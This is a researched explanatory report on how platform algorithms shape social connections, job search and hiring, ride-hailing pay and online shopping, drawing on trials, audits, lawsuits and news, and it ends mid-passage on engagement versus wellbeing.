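Suggestions can also bring people into organised groups. In 2016, a Facebook researcher told colleagues that 64 per cent of all joins to extremist groups came from the company's recommendation tools, as the Wall Street Journal reported in 2020. Like a count of clicks on "Who to Follow", this figure may overstate the effect of suggestions, since some of those people might have found the groups anyway.

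Facebook said it had stopped suggesting political groups to Americans before the November 2020 presidential election, but in January 2021 the news organisation The Markup found that some users were still getting these suggestions. Later that month, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company would keep political groups out of its suggestions for the long term and extend the policy worldwide. The 64 per cent figure therefore describes the tools Facebook used a decade ago.

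A company that controls suggestions can influence which groups grow without banning anyone or deleting a post. For example, it could leave a tenants' association out of its group suggestions and rarely suggest the members to each other. The association would probably grow more slowly, and its organisers could easily blame a lack of interest. LinkedIn's experiments show that a company can change whom millions of people connect with by adjusting its algorithm.

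None of the studies described here found a company using this power to help or hinder a particular group on purpose. They were unlikely to, because most relied on simulations or on data that a company chose to share. Duskin and colleagues point out that Twitter published code for its suggestions in 2023 but withheld key parameters and trained models. To detect favouritism, researchers would need records of which people and groups the software suggested, to whom, and which connections followed.

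### From friends to strangers

People's connections now have less effect on what they see on some of the largest social networks. In November 2025, the American judge James Boasberg ruled that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, did not hold a monopoly in social networking. He found that viewing friends' content took up 17 per cent of Americans' time on Facebook and 7 per cent of their time on Instagram, according to SpaceDaily. Reason Foundation's *Federal Trade Commission fails to convince judge that Meta monopolizes social media* dates the figures to January 2025. Software-selected short videos by strangers dominate both apps.

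In the FTC's case against Meta, Judge Boasberg wrote that people used to open Facebook and Instagram to see their friends' updates, but are now more likely to scroll through recommended content and send some of it to friends as private messages (Tech Policy Press, *Key excerpts Meta wins bout with FTC over Instagram WhatsApp deals*). This shift helped Meta in court because it made the apps look more like their rivals TikTok and YouTube.

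*Facebook's Algorithm in 2026* (Pritchard, 2026) reports that 41 per cent of the Facebook Feed comes from accounts the user does not follow. The shift seems smaller by this measure because the Feed is only one part of the app and the accounts people follow include businesses and celebrities as well as friends. The figure comes from a small technology website, so the court's findings deserve more weight.

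Zuckerberg said that time spent on Instagram grew by a double-digit percentage in the second quarter of 2026 and credited better recommendations, according to InternetUA's *Користувачі проводять дедалі більше часу в Instagram* (2026). As Australia considered requiring platforms to offer a chronological feed, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said that engagement can fall by half when people get one and that their satisfaction drops sharply, according to Constantin's *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm* (2026). The fall in engagement alone doesn't show that people are worse off, since they may close the app once they have seen all their friends' posts.

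## How do algorithms affect who gets which job?

Several algorithms may influence hiring before a person reads an application. Some choose which vacancies and job adverts people see, while others suggest candidates to recruiters or score applications. LinkedIn's experiments showed that even suggested contacts can affect who changes jobs. Researchers can track the effects of algorithms more easily in hiring than in dating, because governments run some of the largest job boards and keep records of who has work.

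### Suggesting vacancies

Sweden's public employment service runs Platsbanken, a job board that carries almost every vacancy advertised online in the country. In *How can AI improve search and matching?*, Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot (2023) tested personal recommendations on the site. Between April 2021 and March 2022, a random half of 1.9 million users saw a list headed "Suggestions for you", and the other half saw the ordinary site.

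The software learned only from clicks, because data protection law, as usually interpreted, kept the service from using employment records for this purpose. It applied the same kind of technique as the study of the Japanese dating platform to the past 30 days of clicks. In effect, it suggested vacancies that people with similar interests had opened. The researchers removed vacancies with more than 200 clicks, roughly the most popular 15 per cent, to avoid sending everyone after the same jobs.

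Users who saw the recommendations clicked on the recommended vacancies 44 per cent more often than the control group did. They clicked on other vacancies slightly less, so their total clicks rose by only 0.4 per cent. Among the roughly 245,000 registered job seekers for whom the study had employment records, the recommendations raised employment by 0.65 per cent. If 400 in every 1,000 would have had a job anyway, that is about three more people in work.

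To see what limited the gain, Le Barbanchon and colleagues examined users' chances of getting the jobs on their lists. The extra applications alone would have raised those chances by 3.1 per cent. But users were less likely to succeed with jobs they would not have applied for on their own, which reduced the gain by about one percentage point. Extra competition between users reduced it by only about 0.05 points, leaving a net gain of around 2 per cent. Recommendations worked better when they pointed to less popular vacancies or jobs further from home.

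The French employment service's site, La Bonne Boîte, directs people to firms that are likely to hire, including some that have not advertised a job. In a trial with 800,000 job seekers, Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues (2024) emailed about 500,000 of them links to particular firms. *The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search* describes how they chose the links to produce the most jobs overall. Their model favoured firms with good hiring prospects but took into account that each extra applicant to a firm is less likely to succeed.

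The emails raised the rate at which people found short-term jobs by 1 per cent. They increased the application rate at recommended firms by only about one percentage point. About one in 143 of the extra applications led to a job, but applications to the recommended firms were 2.7 times as likely to succeed as applications to the average firm on the site.

Other trials have had mixed results. *Do the Long-term Unemployed Benefit from Automated Occupational Advice*, by Belot, Kircher and Muller, reports a British trial of automated suggestions of alternative occupations. The suggestions helped people find stable work, with clear effects among those who used the site to search at least once. Behaghel and colleagues cite another trial in which encouraging people to use a private site with tailored search tips had no effect on employment.

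### Which job is the best suggestion?

A good suggestion is a job the person wants and has some chance of getting. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (Bied, Caillou and colleagues, 2026) combines how much the job seeker wants a job and their chance of getting it in a measure of what they can expect to gain. In the simplified example below, the gain from a job is how much better it would be than continuing to search, measured on an arbitrary scale.

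| Vacancy | Chance of getting the job after applying | Gain from the job | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Museum curator | 1% | 20 | 0.2 |
| Office administrator | 10% | 6 | 0.6 |
| Night-shift packer | 30% | 1 | 0.3 |

An algorithm that ranks jobs by the job seeker's preferences would put the curator's job first, while one that ranks them by the chance of being hired would put the packer's job first. The job seeker would gain most from applying to be an administrator. The full model also includes the cost of applying, the disappointment of rejection and the chance that the person will ignore the suggestion.

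The jobs people prefer differ widely from those they are likely to get. In one study, for the average French job seeker, the vacancy with the best predicted chance of success ranked 2,027th by that person's stated preferences.

Bied and colleagues compared several algorithms in two trials with the French employment service. In 2022, they sent 18,947 people ten suggested vacancies each. One algorithm kept the half of the candidate vacancies with the best hiring prospects and ranked those by the person's preferences. Its suggestions got about 15 per cent more clicks than those ranked by preferences alone. In 2023, with 30,973 people, they added an algorithm that predicted applications and another that combined predictions of applications and hiring with people's preferences. Each led to about twice as many applications as the algorithm based on preferences alone.

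The researchers estimate that the combined algorithm tripled the chance that a suggestion would lead to a hire, but only to around 1 in 10,000. This estimate relies partly on statistical modelling, because very few people got jobs through the suggestions. Everyone in the trials received recommendations, so the results can show which algorithm did better but not whether any of them increased employment.

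### When everyone gets the same tip

A recommendation that works well in a trial can fail when everyone receives it. Suppose 20 people in a town are looking for work. The employers they know of have 8 vacancies, and a care home none of them has heard of has 2.

Without advice, 8 of the 20 find work, or 40 per cent. In a trial, the job centre tells two of them about the care home, and both get jobs there, a success rate of 100 per cent. The other 18 compete for the 8 familiar vacancies, so 44 per cent of them find work. The trial looks very successful, and nobody is worse off.

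The job centre then gives all 20 the same advice, and they all apply to the care home. Two get jobs, and the other 8 vacancies stay empty. The advice was correct and helped everyone who received it in the trial, but giving it to all 20 reduces the number who find work from 8 to 2.

*The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice* (Altmann, Glenny and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar, though less extreme, result from a trial in Denmark with about 92,000 people receiving unemployment benefits. Some saw how many vacancies there were in their chosen occupations, some saw suggestions of related occupations, and some saw both. The researchers also varied the share of job seekers who got advice in each region.

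In regions where fewer than half of job seekers received advice, either kind alone raised recipients' hours and earnings by 8.5 to 9.5 per cent over the following year. Where more than three quarters received it, recipients did no better than the control group. Job seekers with similar profiles had received similar advice and were competing for the same jobs. People without advice did not suffer and may even have benefited, like the 18 people in the town. *Direct and indirect effects of online job search advice*, a shorter summary by the same researchers for IZA World of Labor, puts the gain in the low-advice regions at "more than 5%", so the size of the gain is less certain than the difference between regions.

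The Swedish trial found little displacement, perhaps because it left out the most popular vacancies and gave each person a different list. But only half of the users saw recommendations, and in Denmark the gains disappeared when a much larger share saw them. The Swedish results therefore don't rule out more crowding if every user had a list.

### What a job board is paid for

A public employment service exists to get people into work, while many commercial job boards charge employers for each listing or click. Suppose a board earns $1 a click and has room for one more advert. An advert promising easy money from home would get 100 clicks and lead to one hire, while an advert for bus drivers would get 40 clicks and lead to four. The board would earn $60 more by showing the first, although the second would put three more people in work. If employers notice that clicks rarely lead to hires, they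 may stop paying, which gives the board some reason to care about hires too.

A job board that charges per listing can also grow without filling more jobs. *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency* (Wiles and Horton, 2025) reports an experiment in which an online labour market offered some employers an AI-written first draft of their job post. These employers were 19 per cent more likely to post a job, but the number of matches did not rise. The additional posts came from employers who were less serious about hiring, and the AI-written drafts were more generic, so job seekers wasted time on these posts.

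Public and commercial recommenders often predict the same things. According to Bied and colleagues, Indeed's system predicts clicks and applications, and LinkedIn's predicts applications and which jobs people save. The Swedish public system predicted clicks and still raised employment. The French trials included one algorithm that predicted applications and another designed to approximate the researchers' measure of job seekers' welfare. The first did almost as well on that measure as the second.

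Clicks and applications can therefore be reasonable proxies when the operator has no financial interest in them. A public service is also freer to correct for their faults. Platsbanken left out its most clicked vacancies to limit crowding, which would lose money for a board paid by the click. No trial has compared a public and a commercial recommender on the same job seekers, so the effect of this difference on employment is unknown.

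### Who gets to see a job advert

Employers also advertise on social networks, where an advert can reach mostly men or mostly women even if the employer asked for both. The platform usually runs an automatic auction for each advertising space on a user's screen. The auction favours adverts with high bids that the user seems likely to click.

Suppose a haulage firm offers $1 a click for an advert for lorry drivers. The software predicts that 2 per cent of men and 1 per cent of women will click, so showing the advert is worth 2 cents for a man and 1 cent for a woman. A shoe shop's advert is worth 1.5 cents for either. The haulage firm therefore wins every space on men's screens and none on women's, even though a third of the people who would have clicked on the job are women.

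In 2019, Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues tested how Facebook delivers adverts by buying job adverts with identical target audiences. They estimated that the people reached were 90 per cent male and 72 per cent white for lumber jobs, 85 per cent female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75 per cent Black for taxi jobs.

Advertising prices can also skew who sees a job advert. Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker ran an advert for careers in science and technology in 191 countries, and over 20 per cent more men than women saw it. Women who saw it were no less likely than men to click. Other advertisers paid more to reach young women, so an algorithm set to keep costs down showed the advert to more men.

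In 2021, Basileal Imana, Aleksandra Korolova and John Heidemann tested whether qualifications explain who is shown a job ad. They advertised pairs of jobs that needed the same skills but had different shares of men and women. One pair of ads was for delivery drivers at Domino's, where most drivers are men, and at Instacart, which has more women. Facebook showed the Instacart ad to a larger share of women, a difference that qualifications could not explain. The researchers found no such skew on LinkedIn, so automated delivery does not inevitably produce it.

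After a 2022 settlement with the American government over housing adverts, Meta built a system that compares the people an advert has reached with everyone eligible to see it, then adjusts later delivery to narrow the gap. Meta said it would extend the system to job adverts in the United States. In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta's algorithm had discriminated by sex when showing job adverts to Dutch users. The institute's rulings are not legally binding.

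### Which candidates a recruiter sees

Algorithms can also search for workers on an employer's behalf. In an early experiment on oDesk, an online freelance market that later became part of Upwork, the site recommended workers whom employers could invite to apply. *The effects of algorithmic labor market recommendations* (Horton, 2017) reports that employers who received recommendations filled 20 per cent more of their technical vacancies. This did not seem to reduce hiring of workers the site had not recommended.

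By contrast, hiring fell slightly on the freelance platform studied by Haanwinckel and colleagues, which promoted workers who had paid for membership.

Newer products take over more of the recruiter's work. LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant, introduced in October 2024, takes a recruiter's description of a job, searches for candidates, draws up a shortlist and drafts messages to them. In September 2025, OpenAI announced plans for a jobs platform that would use AI to match workers with employers. Such tools could create congestion on the workers' side if a thousand recruiters ask the same assistant for an experienced nurse in Leeds and it sends them all to the same few people.

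### One algorithm at many employers

In a 2021 paper on "algorithmic monoculture", the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that employers can make worse hires when they all adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than their own recruiters.

Suppose two firms each need to hire one of three applicants, and only Rosa would be good at the job. A coin toss decides which firm chooses first. Each firm can use its own recruiter or an algorithm that both can buy.

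| | Ranks Rosa first | Ranks Rosa second | Ranks Rosa last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either firm's recruiter | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| The algorithm | 60% | 20% | 20% |

If both firms rely on their recruiters, the firm that chooses first hires Rosa half the time. Otherwise it hires one of the weaker applicants, and the other firm's recruiter makes a fresh judgment. That recruiter picks Rosa if she is first on their list, or if she is second and the first firm has hired the person above her. The chance of this is 50 per cent plus half of 30 per cent, or 65 per cent. One of the two firms therefore hires Rosa with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.825.

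If both firms use the algorithm, the one that chooses first hires her 60 per cent of the time. The other firm has the same list, so it hires her only when the algorithm ranks her second, which happens 20 per cent of the time. One of the two firms therefore hires her 80 per cent of the time. Although the algorithm is better than either recruiter, a second copy of it can't correct the first one's mistakes the way a second recruiter can.

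The firms may still both buy it. This table gives one firm's chance of hiring Rosa, averaged over the coin toss.

| | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its recruiter | 41.3% | 38.0% |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 47.5% | 40.0% |

Each firm has a better chance of hiring Rosa if it uses the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. Both therefore adopt it, and each firm's chance falls from 41.3 to 40 per cent. An accurate enough algorithm would avoid this problem. If it ranked Rosa first 70 per cent of the time and second 20 per cent of the time, one of the firms would hire her 90 per cent of the time.

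A shared algorithm could also shut the same people out everywhere. Kleinberg and Raghavan mention this as a "common concern", but *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) notes that they do not explicitly endorse it. Suppose ten employers each reject half of their applicants. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten reject a given applicant is 0.5 to the power of ten, or about 0.1 per cent. If they all follow one algorithm that gives each person the same answer every time, all ten reject the same half. The average applicant passes five screenings in both cases, but in the second case half of the applicants pass all ten and half pass none.

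*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) provides the first evidence of this from real screening decisions. Its data follow the same applicants across several employers and come from pymetrics, a company that assesses applicants with short computer games. Several employers used each of 42 pymetrics models, so an applicant rejected by a model at one company would automatically fail at any other company using it. Applicants would have to apply for 25 jobs to reduce the risk of being rejected by all of them to below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 jobs if employers' decisions were independent.

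The paper compares this with an earlier study of ordinary hiring, which sent 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies. In that study, the share of applicants rejected by every company was almost exactly what independent decisions would produce. This suggests that the excess in the pymetrics data comes from shared screening. The pymetrics results support the concern about exclusion, but the paper did not test whether the employers hired worse people. The results also cover only one supplier, and employers that use different products may make less similar decisions.

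Employers with a fixed number of vacancies have to reject someone, so a change that helps one applicant may hurt another. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* considers the argument that, because of this, people whom a shared algorithm rejects everywhere have a reasonable complaint only if a practical, cheap alternative would reduce the number of people rejected everywhere, not just change who they are. The paper describes a man who discovered that every firm he had applied to used the same algorithm, which had apparently marked him down for a mental health condition. Separate assessments might have given him a chance at one of those firms.

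### The case against Workday

An American lawsuit, *Mobley v. Workday*, is testing whether a company that sells hiring software can be liable for discrimination. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools and received no offers, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights. He alleges that the software discriminates by race, age and disability.

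One of the disputed tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares an application with the job description and gives the employer a rating such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", according to a court order reproduced in Midpage's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Mobley alleges that Workday's tools learn from biased data and reflect employers' prejudices.

In July 2024, the court dismissed Mobley's claim of intentional discrimination but allowed claims of disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group whether or not anyone intended it. Workday is not the employer, so these claims depend on the theory that it acts as the employers' agent. In May 2025, the court let other applicants aged 40 or over join the age claim. Mobley only had to meet a "low bar" at this stage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). In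 July 2026, the judge refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under federal age discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up this group and refuse the plaintiffs' request for wider classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's arguments that it made none of the hiring decisions, that each customer switches on and configures the features, and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined.

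Workday also says that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. If so, the features played no part in many of those rejections. But most applications fail anyway, so rejections in both groups are weak evidence on whether the software made rejection more likely. Testing that would require comparing rejection rates for similar applicants, and Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained do not include applicants' ages.

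The applicants have a stronger case for suing as a group if the tools rate people in much the same way for every employer. If employers configure the tools differently, their decisions may be less alike than those of companies sharing one pymetrics model. The judge will hear both of Workday's motions on 9 March 2027, and the court has not yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

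## What happens when the platform also sets prices or competes with its sellers?

A job board suggests vacancies but leaves the wage to the employer. A ride-hailing company chooses the driver, the fare and the driver's pay, so it can earn more from a trip by charging the passenger more or paying the driver less. Amazon lets outside sellers set their own prices, but it decides whose offer shoppers see first, and it sells competing products of its own.

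### How Uber picks a driver

At first, Uber gave each passenger the closest free driver as soon as the request came in. It now waits a few seconds and matches a batch of nearby passengers and drivers together. Uber's *Matching riders with drivers* illustrates the difference with two passengers. Under the old method, the first gets a driver two minutes away, which leaves the second with one nine minutes away, a total wait of 11 minutes. With batching, the software can swap the drivers so that each passenger waits four minutes, a total of eight, which saves the second passenger five minutes but adds two to the first passenger's wait.

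Uber says location matters most in its matching, measured by driving time rather than distance, and that it also considers the type of car and special rules such as airport queues. Uber claims that its matching saves "10 years of people's time" every day, which is about 16 seconds a trip if there are 20 million trips a day.

Uber may have aims besides shorter waits when it matches drivers with trips. In February 2024, its chief executive told investors that the company was focusing on "targeting of different trips to different drivers" based on the drivers' preferences and behaviour.

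### How the fare and the driver's pay came apart

Uber originally charged passengers by time and distance and kept a fixed percentage of the fare (in Britain, 20 and later 25 per cent), so the driver's pay rose with the fare.

In the United States, Uber's passenger fares and driver pay began to separate. By 2016, Uber was quoting passengers a price in advance but still paying drivers by the mile and minute, so a driver who found a shorter route earned less although the passenger paid the same (Fortune, 2016). The next year, Uber told drivers in 14 large markets that it could raise fares according to destination and time of day without raising their pay (Fortune, 2017).

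In 2021, Uber began using a separate formula for drivers' pay in some American cities, offering them a single sum for each trip that depends partly on demand at the destination. The Markup's *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022) noted that Uber had not made all the factors clear. Uber introduced a similar system, known as dynamic pricing, in Britain in 2023, starting with London.

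Suppose a trip costs £20 and Uber keeps 25 per cent, so the driver gets £15 and Uber gets £5. If Uber raises the fare to £24 under this arrangement, the driver gets £18 and Uber gets £6. Once pay is separate from the fare, Uber can charge £24, still pay the driver £15 and keep £9.

Uber's *How can pricing serve riders and drivers?* defends the variable fee by saying it lets the company promise riders and drivers a price before the trip and absorb the loss if the journey takes longer than expected. Uber also says that higher fees on some trips pay for lower fares on others, which brings drivers more work.

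Users can do little to check this. American drivers see the pay, pickup point and destination before they accept, but Uber no longer posts rates for time and distance. British drivers cannot see the passenger's fare in the app, and Uber forbids them to ask. Since about the end of 2024, Uber has told them its average share for the week, but not its share of each trip.

Passengers may also wonder whether others pay the same fare. When Consumer Reports had volunteers check fares for identical routes, the median gap between the highest and lowest price groups was 42.4 per cent, though some volunteers had discounts. In its *Comment on Consumer Reports Study* (2026), Uber attributes the gap to changing market conditions and denies that it personalises prices. Requesting the same trip repeatedly from many accounts at the same second would help to settle this, because if prices are personalised,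 some accounts should pay more every time.

### What drivers' own records showed

Data protection law in Britain and the EU lets people request the data a company holds about them. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, used this right to study Uber's pay in Britain. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that campaigns for gig workers, requested the data on behalf of 258 drivers. Uber typically sent 40 to 45 files for each driver. The files did not show which trip each payment was for, so the researchers matched payments to trips by time. The records covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

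| Average pay per hour, adjusted for inflation | Year before dynamic pricing | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Counting time spent waiting for a job | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Counting only time driving to or carrying passengers | £37.01 | £35.91 |

Drivers still had to pay for fuel, insurance and repairs out of these sums. The figure in the first row fell by 14 per cent and the figure in the second by 3 per cent, so longer waiting explains most of the loss. The two rows imply that drivers had a job for about 60 per cent of their time on the app before the change and 53 per cent after it. Drivers told the researchers that Uber had recruited too many people. Uber doesn't pay for waiting time, so extra drivers cost it little and make it easier to find a car for each passenger.

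Of 114 drivers with records throughout the two years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. Those who earned more tended to accept slightly more of the trips they were offered. Some drivers suspected that the software sent fewer offers to drivers who turned trips down, but this small difference cannot prove it.

Uber's average share of each fare stayed at 25 per cent, while the median rose from 25 to 29 per cent. Uber kept more than half of some fares, and on other trips it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. Its percentage was highest on expensive trips, so the average understates its share of the total passengers paid.

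| | Uber's cut of a £10 fare | Uber's cut of a £40 fare | Average percentage | Total kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed percentage | 25%, or £2.50 | 25%, or £10 | 25% | £12.50 |
| Higher percentage on the expensive trip | 10%, or £1 | 40%, or £16 | 25% | £17 |

The average percentage is the same in both rows, but Uber's share of the total money rises from 25 to 34 per cent. Binns and colleagues estimate that Uber kept £8.47 from each hour a driver spent on jobs between January 2020 and February 2022, and £11.70 between March 2023 and October 2024, a rise of 38 per cent. They do not mention adjusting this figure for inflation. British consumer prices rose by about a fifth between the two periods, so the real increase may be much smaller.

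The researchers also tested whether pay had become harder to predict. A model trained on trips from 2022 predicted pay in 2023 worse than guessing the average every time. The researchers conclude that drivers' knowledge of which trips pay well may no longer help them. But a model trained on 2019 trips explained 83 per cent of the variation in pay in 2024, so old knowledge can't have become useless. Models trained after the change also predicted pay well, which suggests that drivers could learn the new pattern.

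The 258 drivers are a small sample of the about 100,000 in Britain, and drivers who sign up with a campaign group may be unhappier than most. The study also cannot separate the effect of dynamic pricing from changes in traffic, passenger demand or the number of drivers.

### Uber's reply and the dispute over its share

The BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline* reports that Uber did "not recognise the figures" and said its average weekly share had been stable for several years. As the two-trip example shows, the average percentage can stay the same while the company keeps more of the money. TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025) quotes Uber as saying that British drivers earned more than £1 billion between January and March 2025, up on the year before. Total earnings can grow while hourly pay falls if more people drive or drivers work longer hours.

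American estimates of the share of fares that Uber keeps vary widely. *FairFare* (2025), which pooled data from 76,625 rides by 45 drivers, puts it at 30 per cent. NELP's *Unpacking Uber Lyfts Take Rates July 2025 Update* (2025), from a workers' rights group, cites research at Columbia Business School that found a rise from about 32 to 42 per cent by the end of 2024. The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup* reports that Len Sherman of Columbia later found Uber kept more than half the fare on some rides, but he had records from only three drivers. Uber disputes his estimates and reports an average of 21 per cent, according to FeedBagel's *Uber's take rate exceeds 50% in some cities, driver study finds*.

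Small samples explain some of the disagreement, and different definitions of Uber's share may explain more. In Britain, Uber subtracts passengers' discounts and outside charges from its share, while Binns and colleagues do not. If a discount cuts the price of a £20 trip to £16 and the driver gets £14, Uber's share is £2 by its own method and £6 by theirs.

Lyft, Uber's main American rival, guarantees drivers at least 70 per cent of fares each week. *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (2026) notes that drivers who used to keep more might see the guarantee as an attempt to take a bigger cut. But it limits the company's share of total fares. In the second row of the two-trip example, the driver gets £33 of £50, so a 70 per cent guarantee would add £2.

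In September 2026, a Worker Info Exchange body sued Uber in Amsterdam on behalf of drivers in seven European countries, claiming that the company's pay system has pushed down earnings and broken privacy laws (Booth, 2026, *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*). Oxera, a consultancy commissioned by the claimants, estimates that affected British drivers have lost an average of £5,300 a year since 2021 (Richardson, 2026, *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*). Dynamic pricing reached London two years into that period, so the figure does not measure its effect alone.

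### Which seller gets the sale?

Several sellers often offer the same product on Amazon. Amazon chooses one seller's offer for the Buy Box, the part of the product page with the main purchase buttons. It considers price, delivery and the seller's record, though it does not publish the exact formula. Shoppers can look for the other offers, but many will take the default.

The best seller for the buyer may not be the most profitable one for the shop. Suppose a shop is choosing between two sellers of a kettle that a buyer values at $50. Both pay 10 per cent commission. Seller B also uses the shop's warehouse, which earns the shop another $3 and delivers the kettle a day sooner. The buyer values the extra speed at $1.

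| | Seller A | Seller B |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $40 | $44 |
| Buyer's gain from the purchase | $10 | $7 |
| Shop's income from the sale | $4 | $7.40 |
| Chance that the buyer accepts this offer | 60% | 45% |
| Buyer's expected gain | $6.00 | $3.15 |
| Shop's expected income | $2.40 | $3.33 |

Product A ranks first by value to the buyer, but B ranks first by the shop's income. Without the warehouse income, B would bring in only $1.98 and the shop would choose A too, so a percentage commission alone does not create the conflict here. Even with the warehouse income, the shop gains only 93 cents by featuring B, and a small loss of future sales could outweigh that gain.

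The European Commission suspected Amazon of a similar bias towards its own retail business and sellers who used its delivery services. In December 2022, the Commission accepted binding promises from Amazon to treat all sellers equally when filling the Buy Box, and to display a second offer if it differs enough from the first in price or delivery. The promises last five to seven years.

### Own brands and paid placement

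Amazon also makes some of the products it ranks. *When the Umpire is also a Player* (2021) counted about 158,000 of them, sold under 45 brands such as AmazonBasics.

In a 2023 paper, the economists Chiara Farronato, Andrey Fradkin and Alexander MacKay tested whether Amazon favours its own brands in search results. Volunteers installed a browser extension that recorded what they searched for and where each product appeared. Amazon's brands ranked higher than other products with similar observable features. This advantage was 30 to 60 per cent as large as the boost products got from paying for sponsored placement.

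The comparison can't show that shoppers were worse off. Amazon's products might be more reliable in ways the researchers could not observe. If customers returned them less often, for example, a fair ranking would put them higher.

A platform can use adverts to favour its own brands. *Auditing the Grid-Based Placement of Private Label Products* (2024) collected results for 101 popular searches over ten days on Amazon and the Indian shop Flipkart. Both companies promoted their own brands in sponsored results, Amazon considerably more than Flipkart. *Antitrust, Amazon, and Algorithmic Auditing* (2024) examined the related items that Amazon recommends beside batteries. Amazon's own batteries appeared an average of 520 times among sponsored recommendations and 46 times among ordinary ones. When an Amazon brand buys a sponsored place, Amazon is paying itself, so its real cost is the money another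 advertiser would have paid.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American competition and consumer protection agency, and 22 states accuse Amazon of secretly overcharging advertisers by more than $20 billion, according to Law360's *FTC, AGs Say Amazon Pocketed $20B With Fraudulent Auctions*.

### How the Buy Box can raise prices elsewhere

An FTC lawsuit filed in September 2023 concerns the prices sellers charge on other websites. According to *Price Fixing* (Rhodes, 2026), the FTC says that since 2015 Amazon has removed sellers' offers from the Buy Box when it finds a lower price elsewhere.

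Suppose a seller charges $50 for a lamp on Amazon, pays $15 in fees and keeps $35. Selling through her own website costs her $5 a lamp, so she could charge $42 there and keep $37. The buyer would save $8 and she would earn $2 more. But if she would lose the Buy Box by charging less on her website, and most of her customers are on Amazon, she will probably charge $50 on both sites. People who never shop at Amazon then pay more because of Amazon's rule.

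The FTC and the states suing with it put the cost to American consumers at more than $11 billion a year. Amazon says its pricing rules are about customer trust. That argument has some merit, since a shopper who pays $50 for a lamp and then finds it for $42 elsewhere may feel cheated. But the rules can prevent this and still raise prices overall, if sellers respond by charging more elsewhere instead of less on Amazon.

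Judge John Chun is due to hear the FTC's case against Amazon in Seattle, without a jury, from 29 March 2027. The date may move because the two sides disagree over whether delays to a related California trial should push it back, according to Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*. Shoppers are also suing Amazon over higher prices on Walmart's and eBay's marketplaces, and a judge has let part of that case proceed as a class action, according to Law360's *Consumers Win Partial Class Cert. In Amazon Antitrust Suit*. Sellers say that Amazon's fees and policies have got worse since the FTC sued, according to Knox (2026), in *Amazon’s Monopoly Problem Is Growing*, an article in a left-leaning magazine.

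### What central matching saves

A company that can see every passenger and driver can avoid a lot of waste. In a 2016 study of American cities, the economists Judd Cramer and Alan Krueger found that drivers for UberX, Uber's standard service, spent about a 30 per cent higher share of their working time with a passenger than taxi drivers did. They attributed this to better matching, but also to Uber's size, its flexible working hours and prices, and inefficient taxi regulations, so matching alone explains only part of the difference.

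Central records can also discourage cheating. Meng Liu, Erik Brynjolfsson and Jason Dowlatabadi compared Uber and taxi trips in New York between the same places at the same time. On airport routes with a metered fare, taxi drivers drove 8 per cent further than Uber drivers on average, and further still with passengers from out of town. They took no detours when the airport fare was fixed, which suggests that they were lengthening metered trips to raise the fare. Uber records the route, and its passengers can easily complain about a detour.

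Online shops offer similar benefits. No buyer could compare the offers of all of Amazon's nearly 3 million active sellers, and a buyer can rarely tell from a photo whether a charger is fake. A shop that tracks complaints across all its customers can remove a dishonest seller before most buyers encounter that seller. These benefits are harder to measure than a taxi's detour, partly because the shop holds the records of complaints and returns.

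A company can provide all of these benefits without hiding its cut or varying it from trip to trip. For years, Uber matched British passengers and drivers centrally, and its cut was a fixed percentage that both could know.

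## Can a platform optimise for wellbeing, and has it worked?

Even a company that took no hidden cut and wanted only to help its users would have to decide what to measure. Its records show what people clicked and how long they stayed, but not whether they were glad afterwards. In April 2023, Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replies, retweets and pauses of at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). A reply may mean that someone enjoyed a post or that it made them furious.

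### More use, less benefit

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform to a party host who refills an empty bowl of crisps, when some of the guests were hoping the host would take it away. The paper models a user with an impulsive side, which reaches for the next item, and a considered side, which weighs up the whole visit. The platform in the model tries to serve its users' interests, but it can observe only how long they stay.

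The user looks at posts one at a time. After each post, the considered side still wants more with probability q. While that interest lasts, a post is worth v on average and costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. Each post also has a probability p of hooking the impulsive side, in which case the user moves on to the next one without thinking. Once the considered side has had enough, the user can leave only when a post fails to hook them. On average,

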